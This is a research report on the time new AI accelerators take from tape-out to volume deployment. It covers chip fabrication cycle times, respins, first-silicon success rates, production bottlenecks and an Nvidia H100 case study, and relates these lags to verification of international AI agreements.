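# How long new AI accelerators take to get from first silicon to volume deployment

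## The steps between a finished chip design and a working cluster

An AI accelerator is a processor package, with its own memory, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia is the largest seller and calls its accelerators GPUs; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the others. Most designers do not own a chip factory, so they send finished designs to a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and then wait months before the chips do any useful work. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) put the time from the start of design to installation in a production data centre at 18 to 24 months in many cases. That time covers the design work and the lag between a finished design and a working machine.

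This lag also matters to people working on international AI agreements. An agreement that limits large-scale AI needs some way of catching violations, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes among the things to check that nobody has a hidden AI data centre or a large scattered collection of AI chips. If a state started making AI chips in breach of such an agreement, its computing power would grow only once the chips were running. The time between the factory starting and the chips running limits how much warning other states could get.

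### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator does its arithmetic on a die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, which is a disc on which a factory prints many dies at once. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure (the reticle limit). The largest accelerators need more area than that, so designers now place two or more dies side by side. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the dies and supply them with data. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the dies and memory on a shared base, and the finished package is one accelerator.

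Each package in Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, holds two dies of the maximum printable size, according to Lockwood, and 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* (2026). Nvidia sells the packages in two main forms, both described at the January launch (Nvidia, 2026). One is a server board with eight packages. The other is a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 packages, 36 ordinary processors, and the switches and network chips that connect them. Many racks wired to work on one task make a cluster. A shortage of any one part can hold up the rest, since neither a die without its memory nor a rack without its switches is usable.

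Counts of "chips" can mislead for the same reason. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped six million GPUs from the Blackwell generation, Rubin's predecessor. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, points out that Huang was counting dies. The number of accelerators was three million. Nvidia also planned to rename the 72-package Rubin rack "NVL144", after its 144 dies, but later went back to NVL72.

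### From tape-out to first useful work

Tape-out is when a finished design goes to the factory for mask-making. Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and one set for an advanced design costs tens of millions of dollars. Because of this cost, design teams check the design extensively beforehand. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* estimates that verification takes up to 70% of a project's total effort.

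The factory makes the masks and runs the first wafers. Getting from tape-out to a finished chip takes roughly six months, or less for a customer willing to pay substantially more, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2025). The first chips to come back are called first silicon. Engineers power them on, look for faults and get software to run, a process called bring-up. The first version rarely goes into production, according to SemiAnalysis, and each corrected version (a respin) needs new masks and adds months. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects reported success on first silicon and 75% had slipped behind schedule. A vendor sponsored that survey, the answers are self-reported, and it covers many kinds of chips, so it is a poor guide to how a team as experienced as Nvidia's will do.

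Once the silicon works well enough, the maker begins sampling, which means sending early units to customers, who test them and start adapting their software and servers. A company that designs a chip for its own use can skip most of this step. OpenAI has engineering samples of its first accelerator, Jalapeño, in its own lab and reports that they run AI models at the speed and power planned for production.

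A working sample needs more engineering before it becomes a product, and planners tend to forget this work, according to the trade site AnySilicon. Engineers have to measure how the chip behaves across the extremes of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. They also have to raise the yield (the share of parts good enough to sell), refine the tests that sort good parts from bad, and show that the chip will last.

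The units installed in data centres are made later than any of these samples. Each die comes from a production wafer and is tested, packaged with HBM at a packaging plant, tested again and mounted on a board. Server makers then build the boards into racks. In a May release, Nvidia (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries involved in this work for Rubin. The racks go to a site that must already have cooling, networking and enough electricity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates at roughly twice the rated power of the accelerators alone. Technicians connect the racks, replace anything that arrived faulty and load the software. First useful work means the first real training run or the first requests from paying users, not a demonstration.

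### Four intervals, and why they do not simply add up

The milestones divide the lag into four intervals.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out to first silicon | the finished design goes to the factory for mask-making | the first testable chips come back |
| First silicon to customer samples | the first testable chips come back | customers have early units to test |
| Samples to volume shipment | customers have early units to test | the product reaches a set share of its maker's revenue |
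| Shipment to a running cluster | accelerators leave for a particular site | they do useful work there together |

The typical lengths of the four rows can't simply be added together. For one product with four known dates, the first three intervals do add up, because each begins where the last one ended. But the fourth starts separately at each site, so a favoured customer can have a cluster running before the product reaches volume shipment.

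The work behind the milestones also overlaps. A maker in a hurry orders production wafers before it has finished testing the first chips, and accepts that it may have to scrap those wafers. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Next-Gen Rubin GPUs Enter Production*, which relayed a report from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, Huang said in autumn 2025 that Nvidia had received its first Rubin GPUs in the lab and, a few days later, that Rubin was already entering the production line. Such remarks are loose, but the overlap is plausible. Server makers were building Rubin systems in May 2026, months before the date Nvidia had set for production shipments. Customers also plan buildings before the chips are available. Nvidia's January release named Microsoft's future data centres as sites for Rubin racks before anyone could buy them.

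Wang writes that in chip development generally, designing a candidate, proving it acceptable and committing it to silicon overlap but advance at different rates. Speeding up one stage can make the next one the bottleneck. Similarly, finishing a data centre early does not get the cluster running sooner if the memory arrives late.

Respins, by contrast, lengthen the schedule, because they send a product back to the first row of the table while customers are still testing the old version. AnySilicon warns against schedules that assume each phase will succeed on the first pass. Adding up typical stage lengths can therefore overestimate the total time by ignoring overlaps, or underestimate it by leaving out repeated stages. It is safer to measure the time between two dated milestones for a single product.

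### Two thresholds for "volume"

A maker can ship a hundred accelerators long before it ships a hundred thousand, so this report defines two volume milestones, neither of which is an industry standard. Volume shipment begins in the first quarter in which a product brings in at least a tenth of its maker's accelerator revenue. Volume deployment begins when at least 100,000 accelerators of one type are running.

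The first threshold can be dated from earnings reports. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter. Even though that total includes networking as well as accelerators, Rubin made up almost 19% of it, so Rubin passed the threshold in its first quarter of sales.

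But a tenth of revenue represents very different numbers of chips at different companies. Epoch AI puts computing hardware and related services at 80 to 85% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in recent years, so a tenth of that computing revenue would be about $9 billion in that quarter. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 for a mainstream Blackwell accelerator, that is more than 200,000 accelerators. A small maker could reach a tenth of its revenue with a few thousand. The revenue test hardly works for a company like Google, which does not disclose volumes for its own accelerators, the TPUs. Epoch AI has to estimate them from what Google's design partner, Broadcom, tells investors about its revenue.

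The second threshold therefore counts machines. It also marks the point that matters for computing power, since an accelerator in a warehouse adds none. The figure of 100,000 is about the size of one leading installation in early 2025, when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described the largest as having passed that number. That is a high threshold for an agreement, because Baker and colleagues treat thousands of AI chips working for several months as large-scale use. A state could therefore do something significant well before it reached volume deployment.

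### How the dates become known

Few companies publish a tape-out date at the time, and even a public date can be ambiguous, as with Tesla's AI5, a chip for cars rather than data centres. *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (Electrek, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called the design finished in July 2025 and "almost done" in January 2026, then announced the tape-out on April 15, 2026. That tape-out was at TSMC, and *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports a second one, at Samsung, by July. Anyone measuring AI5's lag from tape-out to deployment therefore has to choose between two starting points several months apart.

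The tape-out date of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has to be calculated. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. That puts tape-out around autumn 2025, more than half a year before OpenAI unveiled the chip in June 2026, so a lag measured from the unveiling would be far too short. OpenAI's own figure, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference*, is nine months from design to tape-out. The two figures presumably count from different starting points.

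Statements about production are even less reliable, because "full production" has no fixed meaning. It can cover anything from the first production wafers to racks leaving the factory. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) observed that Nvidia announced Rubin's production in January, March and May 2026. Nvidia's May release still put the first production shipments in the fall. An analyst who takes the earliest such statement as the start of shipments will date them too early.

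Earnings reports are better evidence, though slow and coarse. Nvidia published its figures for the October quarter on November 17, so a rack shipped in the first days of that quarter didn't appear in public figures until nearly four months later. Companies also seldom break revenue down by product. Epoch AI fills the gaps with prices from press reports and remarks on earnings calls, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its model's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators through October 2025 is about 15% below the three million that Huang's figure implies. That is accurate enough to date events to a quarter, but not to a month. Epoch AI also spreads sales evenly across each reporting period to fit them to calendar quarters, which will place some units too early when output is rising steeply.

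Accelerators that have shipped may not be running yet. Epoch AI tries to count accelerators that are ready to install, and warns that they may take more time to come online. Some may not be in a server yet. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble most Nvidia servers, so an accelerator that Nvidia has already counted as revenue could still be in one of their factories.

Teardowns help where a maker says little. Analysts buy a finished product, open it and identify the dies and memory inside. This is strong evidence of what the chip is and who made it, but it shows only that at least one unit was on sale by that date. Customer announcements have a similar weakness, because a customer may publicize its first rack months before it receives its thousandth. Many announcements also describe plans, which don't establish when deployment actually happened. For example, Broadcom's chief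 executive has promised the first Jalapeño deployment for late 2026.

Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that companies don't disclose, but not which accelerators are inside or whether they are turned on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* therefore combines satellite analysis with Amazon's own statements to estimate the size of two large sites that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main verification methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gathered public data on more than 500 systems but estimated that they made up only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. The first known cluster of a given accelerator may therefore not have been the first. If an earlier one stayed secret, the public record makes the lag before deployment look longer than it was, and a state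 relying on that lag for warning would have less time than it expected.

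## From tape-out to working samples: fabrication, testing and redesign

A new chip takes about six months to go from tape-out to first silicon. It spends most of that time in the factory, much of it waiting for a machine. The time from first silicon to customer samples is harder to predict because it depends on what problems the engineers find.

### Making the masks

Mask engineers add small correction shapes to the design so that it prints accurately. They then convert the result into instructions for an electron-beam machine, which writes the pattern onto the mask. *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2017) cites an industry survey in which mask makers took about 7 days to produce and ship one mask for a 28-nanometre process. The survey's forecast for the newer 10- and 7-nanometre generations was 9.5 days.

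At that rate, a mask shop would take two years to make 80 masks one after another, but it can work on many at once, and the factory can start wafers as soon as it has the masks for the first few layers. Mask-making therefore probably delays the first wafers by weeks rather than months. Multi-beam machines have also cut the time to write a mask from 30 hours to 10.

### The wafer's time in the factory

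Wafers travel through the factory in lots, typically of 25. For each layer, machines coat the wafers with light-sensitive material, expose them through the mask, etch away part of the surface and deposit new material, with cleaning and inspection in between. Because much the same cycle repeats for every layer, engineers estimate the total with a simple product:

time in the factory ≈ number of mask layers × days per layer

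An average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8, according to Semiconductor Engineering, which interviewed Robert Leachman, a professor of operations research at Berkeley. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated compared several published figures and estimated one to two days, with the upper end more likely. According to *Moore's Law Slowing?* (McLellan, 2016), TSMC reported that it had reached 0.6 days per layer on its 28-, 20- and 16-nanometre processes, against a goal of one day.

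The number of layers rose with each generation until TSMC adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints in one step what older machines need four or five masks to print. In *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, Cutress (2019) estimated 90 to 95 masks for TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 75 to 80 for its 5-nanometre process. In *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, McLellan (2020) estimated 70 to 75 for the 5-nanometre process. Both had to infer the numbers because TSMC's chart gave only ratios. The table applies Leachman's range to Cutress's estimates.

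| Process | Mask layers | Days at 1 per layer | Days at 1.5 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 90–95 | 90–95 | 135–143 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 75–80 | 75–80 | 113–120 |
| 5 nm if made without EUV | 110 or more | 110 or more | 165 or more |

Wafers for a 5-nanometre accelerator with 80 layers take 80 days at one day per layer, or between 11 and 12 weeks, and 120 days at 1.5 days per layer, or about 17 weeks. TSMC's best pace from 2016 would cut the time to 48 days, but TSMC reached it on older processes, and factories run more slowly when a process is new. A factory without EUV machines would need at least 30 more masks for the same chip, which would add a month or more. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes the EUV machines, similarly estimated in comments to Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could save at least a month at 7 nanometres.

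For 3-nanometre chips, elapsed time is a better guide to fabrication time than mask counts. In 2022 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that mass production would start in the second half of that year but that revenue would follow only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers take so long to come out. SemiAnalysis noted that TSMC books revenue when it ships wafers. The gap therefore reflects time in the factory, but the dates are too vague to calculate it in days. SemiAnalysis's 2026 primer on chip design puts fabrication at three to four months. It doesn't tie that figure to one process, but its main example of a current design is an AMD accelerator with dies made at 2 and 3 nanometres.

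### Queues and priority lots

Waiting between steps takes up the largest part of a lot's time in the factory. By Little's law, a general result about queues, the average time in the factory equals the number of lots in progress divided by the number started per month. A factory with 12,000 lots in progress that starts 4,000 a month has an average time of three months. One reader of the Semiconductor Engineering article, who appears to have run such factories, commented that a good target is two to three times the theoretical time with no waiting. At that ratio, a lot that takes 120 days spends only 40 to 60 of them being processed.

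A customer can therefore pay to shorten the wait. Factories accept priority lots (hot lots, or hot runs), which go to the front of the queue at each machine. A contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki had seen data in which priority saved at least 30 days on processes that otherwise took more than 100. The price has gone up with demand. DIGITIMES reported that Chinese customers were willing to pay TSMC a 40% premium for "super hot runs". GizChina's *2nm chips in high demand, TSMC accelerates the best bidder* (2026) cites a JPMorgan analysis that customers were agreeing to pay double by January 2026, though Zuhair's *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay* says the same analysis gave a 100% premium as the upper limit. Even at these prices, TSMC doesn't guarantee priority, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*.

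The premium for priority is trivial for first silicon, because the designer needs only a few lots and SemiAnalysis reckons that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. But priority can't speed up a whole factory, since each favoured lot delays the others. EmbeddedRelated explains that the only easy way to shorten the wait for every lot is to start fewer lots. A state that controlled a factory could do that to get its first accelerators sooner, but it would get fewer of them per month.

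### From finished wafers to packaged chips

The finished wafers still have to go through packaging and final testing. Writing for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, during the chip shortage of early 2021, Yinug, in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, gave these figures:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Fabrication, average | 12 weeks |
| Fabrication, advanced processes | 14 to 20 weeks |
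| Assembly, packaging and test | up to 6 weeks more |
| Total | up to 26 weeks |

Fourteen to 20 weeks for 80 layers is 1.2 to 1.75 days per layer, so the rule and the published times roughly agree. Yinug was explaining why the association's members could not raise output quickly, which gave some reason to choose high numbers, but other sources give similar ones. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, allows four to eight weeks for assembly and test. Culpium's sources said in early 2026 that fabrication and packaging at TSMC together take four to six months.

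Yinug also calls the 26 weeks a lead time, meaning the wait from order to delivery. EmbeddedRelated objects that it is only the manufacturing time, and that the two can differ a lot. The difference is large at TSMC, where, according to Culpium, customers now have to commit about six months before manufacturing starts, so they may decide on quantities a year before delivery. A government that took over a factory would not have to wait for a booking.

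Every batch of accelerators must be fabricated, assembled and tested. Each design also goes through mask-making, bring-up and qualification once, and each respin requires repeating part of that work.

### Bring-up and qualification

When first silicon arrives, engineers mount the chips on custom test boards and apply power in stages, checking voltages, currents and clock signals before running any programs. Then they load firmware and run larger and larger programs. They must trace each failure to a cause, which may lie in the chip, the firmware, the board or the test itself. Software teams start work well before the chips arrive, using emulators and reprogrammable chips that imitate the design, so that they have software to run on the first day.

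Faults survive until this point because many of them involve several parts of the system. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes designs in which each block is correct and the software starts up properly in emulation, but the product fails under real operating conditions. Often two teams have made different assumptions that neither wrote down.

Once the chip basically works, engineers measure speed and power on many copies, since no two dies are identical. They vary the voltage and record the highest clock speed at which the chip still gives correct results. For one test processor on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, that speed rose from 1.5 gigahertz at 0.7 volts to 3.25 gigahertz at 1.2 volts, according to Cutress. The maker uses the spread between copies to set the speed and power it can promise and to sort the parts, since it can sell a die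 with a few faulty sections as a slower model.

Reliability takes longest to establish. In burn-in, engineers run chips hot and at raised voltage so that the weak ones fail in the lab. Adding boards lets them test more chips at once but doesn't shorten a test designed to run for weeks. Makers usually release some samples before testing finishes, because customers can adapt software on a chip whose lifetime hasn't been measured. A government in a hurry could install accelerators before they finish reliability testing and replace the ones that fail.

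### What a respin costs

The factory builds a chip from the bottom up, first the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring. The cost of a correction therefore depends on the lowest layer it changes.

If new wiring is enough, the designer changes a few metal layers. A reader who commented on the article by Shan and colleagues, and who has worked on several chip teams, said design teams leave some slack in the layout for such fixes. These fixes are quick, the reader added, because the factory has usually held back many wafers with finished transistors but no wiring, and can put the corrected metal straight onto them. EmbeddedRelated quotes a 2013 report in which Pericom, a maker of much simpler chips, said it could turn part-finished wafers into products in as little as five weeks.

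If an advanced accelerator has 30 of its 80 layers left to process, the corrected wafers will be ready in roughly six to eight weeks. This assumes the 1 to 1.5 days per layer given earlier, plus about 10 days for new masks.

A change to the transistors makes the held wafers useless, so the factory has to start again with blank ones, which takes 13 to 19 weeks by the same arithmetic. Assembly and test can add up to six weeks for either type of change, bringing the total to at most about 14 weeks for a metal change and 25 for a transistor change. Priority lots would shorten both.

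None of this includes the time to find the fault, correct the design and check it again. Checking even a tiny correction can take a long time because, as Wang points out, a one-line change to a signal that reaches many parts of the chip can disturb layout and timing over a wide area. If production wafers are already under way, the maker can save only those that have not yet reached the first changed layer. Makers also change masks for reasons other than logic errors, and Nvidia changed one on Blackwell to improve yield.

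### How often first silicon succeeds

The 14% success rate that Wang cites comes from a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells software for checking chip designs. Siemens wrote the questions for the 2024 edition, analysed the answers and paid Wilson Research Group to run the survey. According to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the survey had 597 participants, and Siemens left its own customer list out of the sample to limit bias. The 14% figure and the finding that 75% of projects were behind schedule exclude participants who work on reprogrammable chips, which need no new masks when a design changes.

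Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that first-silicon success had historically been around 30% and was 24% in the previous edition. Part of the drop to 14% may come from a change in method. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the 2024 edition was the first to recruit people through a commercial sample provider instead of industry lists, and results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. The 2024 report, however, describes a sample drawn from industry lists, and this conflict is a reason for caution about the long-run trend.

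The figure fell further in the newer edition, published in September 2026. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of projects succeeded with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024, and that the great majority of respondents went through several versions before production. The survey recruited participants the same way in both years, so this comparison is sounder. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) lists 604 participants, including 320 who work on chips with fixed designs. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 projects. Most projects were again late.

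Processor and AI-accelerator projects were particularly well represented in the 2026 survey, so it is more relevant to accelerators than a general chip survey would be. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success up to 2024 was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that now design chips they used to buy. The survey supports planning for at least one respin on a new design, although customers may be able to start work on a first version that isn't good enough for production.

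### Tesla's AI5 and the 12 to 18 months

An AI chip built to automotive standards typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, according to Electrek. Tesla announced AI5's tape-out in April 2026 and expects volume production in mid-2027, about 14 months later.

The manufacturing times above help explain the range. A first pass through fabrication, assembly and test takes five or six months, and the production wafers then take about as long, for a total of 10 to 12 months. A 12-month schedule therefore leaves almost no time for bring-up, unless the maker pays for priority or starts production wafers before testing is complete. An 18-month schedule leaves time for bring-up and perhaps one transistor-layer respin.

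AI5's tape-out date is doubtful, even apart from the second tape-out at Samsung. Musk announced the tape-out in April with a picture of the chip, which Shilov describes as the first sample. Since a chip takes months to make after tape-out, either the tape-out had happened months earlier, which would make the lag to mid-2027 longer than 14 months, or the picture showed a mock-up or an earlier test version.

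A car chip goes through the same mask-making, fabrication and debugging as a data-centre accelerator, so AI5 is a fair guide to those steps. Qualification takes longer, though, because a car chip must survive heat, cold and vibration for many years. Its packaging is easier. According to Shilov, AI5 has one fairly small die and what appear to be ordinary memory chips, so it doesn't have to wait for HBM or advanced packaging capacity. Tesla also wants several hundred thousand finished boards before it switches its car production lines, whereas a data-centre operator can turn on its first rack as soon as it arrives.

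### Whether AI design tools shorten the lag

AI tools have sped up parts of chip design, mostly before tape-out. Synopsys, a maker of design software, has reported speed-ups of up to 50 times in one workflow that produces checked design code. Wang warns that such figures don't mean the time to deliver a chip falls by the same amount, since they cover selected tasks and each vendor measures against its own baseline. OpenAI's nine-month design cycle also excludes the work after tape-out.

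The time that AI directly saves after tape-out looks small so far. TSMC uses Nvidia's software to calculate mask corrections on GPUs, and IT-Online reports an improvement of 20 to 50% in "cost effectiveness or cycle time". Even if the whole improvement were in cycle time, it would shorten only a calculation at the start of a process that lasts months. AI can also help engineers trace faults during bring-up, but it does not speed up wafer etching or burn-in tests.

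AI tools could save more time indirectly, by catching more faults before tape-out so that fewer chips need a respin. By the arithmetic above, preventing one transistor-layer respin would save three to six months. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey had taken AI beyond trials in checking chips, mostly to trace faults, write tests and see what the tests had missed, but only 9.0% had it working across the whole checking process. First-silicon success fell over the same two years. That is weak evidence against the tools, because Siemens counted older machine-learning methods as AI and teams designed many of these chips before the current models existed.

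## From samples to volume: how output builds up, and the case of Nvidia's H100

Once a chip is good enough to sell, its maker may need anywhere from a few months to several years to get from the first finished accelerator to the hundred-thousandth. That time depends on the monthly output of the chip factory, the packaging plant and the memory makers. A simple model shows how their output combines. The best documented early case is Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip that was the most widely used AI accelerator in 2023 and 2024.

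### Three flows into one package

An accelerator needs a working die, a place on the packaging line and a set of HBM stacks. Whichever is scarcest sets the monthly output.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | wafers the factory starts per month |
| D | dies on each wafer |
| Y | die yield, the share of dies that work |
| K | dies in each accelerator (one in the H100) |
| C | packages the packaging plant can start per month |
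| P | package yield, the share of packages that work |
| M | HBM stacks that arrive per month |
| S | HBM stacks in each accelerator |

finished accelerators per month = P × the smallest of (W × D × Y ÷ K), C and (M ÷ S)

The package yield multiplies all three flows because a failed package also wastes its die and memory. Epoch AI makes the same assumption when it uses the number of accelerators sold to estimate how many parts were consumed.

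The flows also arrive after different delays. Epoch AI allows about ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, and about eight weeks between the start of packaging, when the memory goes in, and the sale. Suppose fabrication takes four months and everything after it takes two. Accelerators finished in month t then come from wafers started in month t − 6, and from packaging slots and memory available in month t − 2:

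output in month t = P × the smallest of (W in month t − 6 × D × Y ÷ K), (C in month t − 2) and (M in month t − 2 ÷ S)

When a factory starts twice as many wafers, accelerator output doesn't rise for six months. A new packaging line adds accelerators two months after it opens, if there are spare dies and memory to package.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A factory starts 1,000 wafers a month from month 1. Each wafer holds 50 dies and the yield is 40%, so each month's wafers produce 20,000 good dies. The packaging plant can handle 30,000 packages a month, and every package works. Memory makers deliver 200,000 stacks a month, enough for 40,000 accelerators at five stacks each.

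| Case | Good dies | Packaging | Memory for | Output per month | First unit | 100,000th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | month 7 | month 11 |
| Die yield doubles to 80% | 40,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | month 7 | month 10 |
| Packaging halves | 20,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | month 7 | month 13 |
| Both changes | 40,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | month 7 | month 13 |
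| A tenth of the wafers | 2,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 | month 7 | month 56 |

Doubling the yield raises output by only half, because packaging becomes the limit. If packaging has already halved, doubling the yield achieves nothing.

The first unit appears in month 7 in every row, since its date depends only on the delays. The date of the 100,000th also depends on the monthly output:

months to the 100,000th unit ≈ delay to the first unit + 100,000 ÷ monthly output

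An observer who knew only that the first unit appeared in month 7 could not tell whether the 100,000th was four months or four years away. Estimating that would require knowing the number of wafers, the packaging capacity or the memory supply. A respin, however, delays both the first unit and the 100,000th.

Real packaging lines don't start at full capacity. If packaging in the starting case begins at 5,000 a month and gains 5,000 each month until it reaches 30,000, the 100,000th unit comes in month 13 if the maker throws away the dies it can't package at first, and in month 12 if it stores them. Storing them helps because they can later fill packaging capacity that would otherwise be lost.

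### Yield learning

Yield usually starts low and rises as engineers remove the causes of defects. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die:

Y = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, or 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre the formula gives a yield of about 20%, and at 0.1 it gives 44%. For a die of one square centimetre, about the size of a phone chip, the same improvement raises the yield only from 82% to 90%. Yields for large accelerator dies therefore start lower and rise more as the process matures. Makers get more usable dies than the formula predicts, because they can sell some that are partly faulty. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end.

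Learning takes time because engineers have to trace a defect to a machine or a step, make a change and wait for new wafers to see whether it worked. The improvement reaches finished accelerators only months later.

Nvidia avoided much of this wait with the H100. TSMC made the chip on a customised version of its 5-nanometre process, in the same factory as other 5-nanometre chips. It had planned to start volume production on the 5-nanometre process in the first half of 2020, so it had presumably done most of the learning on other customers' chips. The H100's type of packaging, CoWoS-S, is also fairly mature, and Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of packages work. A factory that is new to a process would start with much lower yields.

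### When the H100 taped out

Nvidia has never officially published a tape-out date for the H100, but other dates set rough limits.

The evidence for the earliest date the H100 could have taped out is weak. On July 21, 2021, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Multi-Chip-Module Hopper GPU Rumored To Tape Out Soon* relayed a leak that the chip would soon tape out. Notebookcheck's *Leaker claims Nvidia's Hopper compute GPUs are taping out soon* traced the leak to a since-deleted tweet. Both articles predicted a design with two dies, but the H100 has one, so the people passing on the rumour didn't know the product well.

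The latest possible tape-out date is more certain. *Checking out the NVIDIA H100 in Our First Look at Hopper* (2022) describes how a writer for the hardware site ServeTheHome held an H100 at Nvidia's headquarters in early April 2022. A chip usually takes six months from tape-out to completion, so if that module contained real silicon, tape-out happened in about October 2021 or earlier. With priority lots, it could have been as late as the end of 2021. Nvidia gave better proof of working chips in September 2022, when it published benchmark results that it called the first public demonstration of the H100.

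If the rumour was right about the timing, the H100 taped out between late July and December 2021. Nvidia began shipping it around October 2022, so the lag from tape-out to first shipment was about 10 to 15 months. At least six of those months came after first silicon.

### From "full production" to the cloud

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and promised it from the third quarter, according to insideHPC's *At GTC Nvidia Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022). It was still developing the product at the end of August, when it warned investors that new US export rules might affect its ability to "complete its development of H100 in a timely manner", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The next day the government authorised the exports Nvidia needed to continue that work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US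 Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022).

Less than three weeks later, on September 20, Nvidia (2022) declared the H100 "in full production" and said partners would launch the first products in October. Nvidia's own server, the DGX, slipped to the first quarter of 2023. Gwennap also noted in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* that the H100's first benchmark results were preliminary and fell short of Nvidia's expectations. Nvidia had evidently started production while engineers were still working on the product.

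Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022) confirms that shipments began in the quarter ending October 30. On the investor call, recorded in *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings* (2022), chief financial officer Colette Kress said server makers' systems were available "starting this month", meaning November. She expected "early production shipments" in the following quarter, so the full production of September had not yet yielded much. Even so, by mid-November the Flatiron Institute, a US research centre, already had an H100 system that ranked first in the world for energy efficiency.

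The H100 reached volume shipment, defined here as a tenth of Nvidia's accelerator revenue, no later than the quarter ending in January 2023. Nvidia told investors that H100 revenue in that quarter was already "much higher" than revenue from its predecessor, the A100. The H100 may have passed the threshold a quarter earlier, since fewer than 10,000 units would have been enough at Epoch AI's estimated price.

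Cloud customers had to wait longer. Kress expected the first H100 services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in early 2023. Nvidia and its partners announced new H100 products and services that March, in a release carried by insideBIGDATA. According to Nvidia, these companies were deploying Hopper and older systems "in volume" by August.

### How many H100s Nvidia shipped

Nvidia didn't publish quarterly unit numbers, but the market research firm Omdia published estimates for two quarters of 2023. A second set of estimates is based on revenue. Each quarter's data centre revenue is multiplied by the share that came from computing products in that fiscal year, then by the 80% assigned to the H100 and its successor, the H200, and divided by Epoch AI's price range. The 80% is Epoch AI's rough figure for 2023 and 2024 as a whole, so the estimate for a single quarter could be far off.

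| Period | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to January 2023 | 35,000–75,000 H100s | revenue, with the H100 at 40–80% of computing sales |
| April to June 2023 | over 300,000 H100s | Omdia |
| May to July 2023 | 190,000–250,000 H100s | revenue |
| August to October 2023 | nearly 500,000 H100s and A100s | Omdia |
| August to October 2023 | 270,000–350,000 H100s | revenue |
| May to July 2024 | 580,000–750,000 H100s and H200s | revenue |
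| October to December 2024 | about 680,000 H200s, probably including H100s | Epoch AI |

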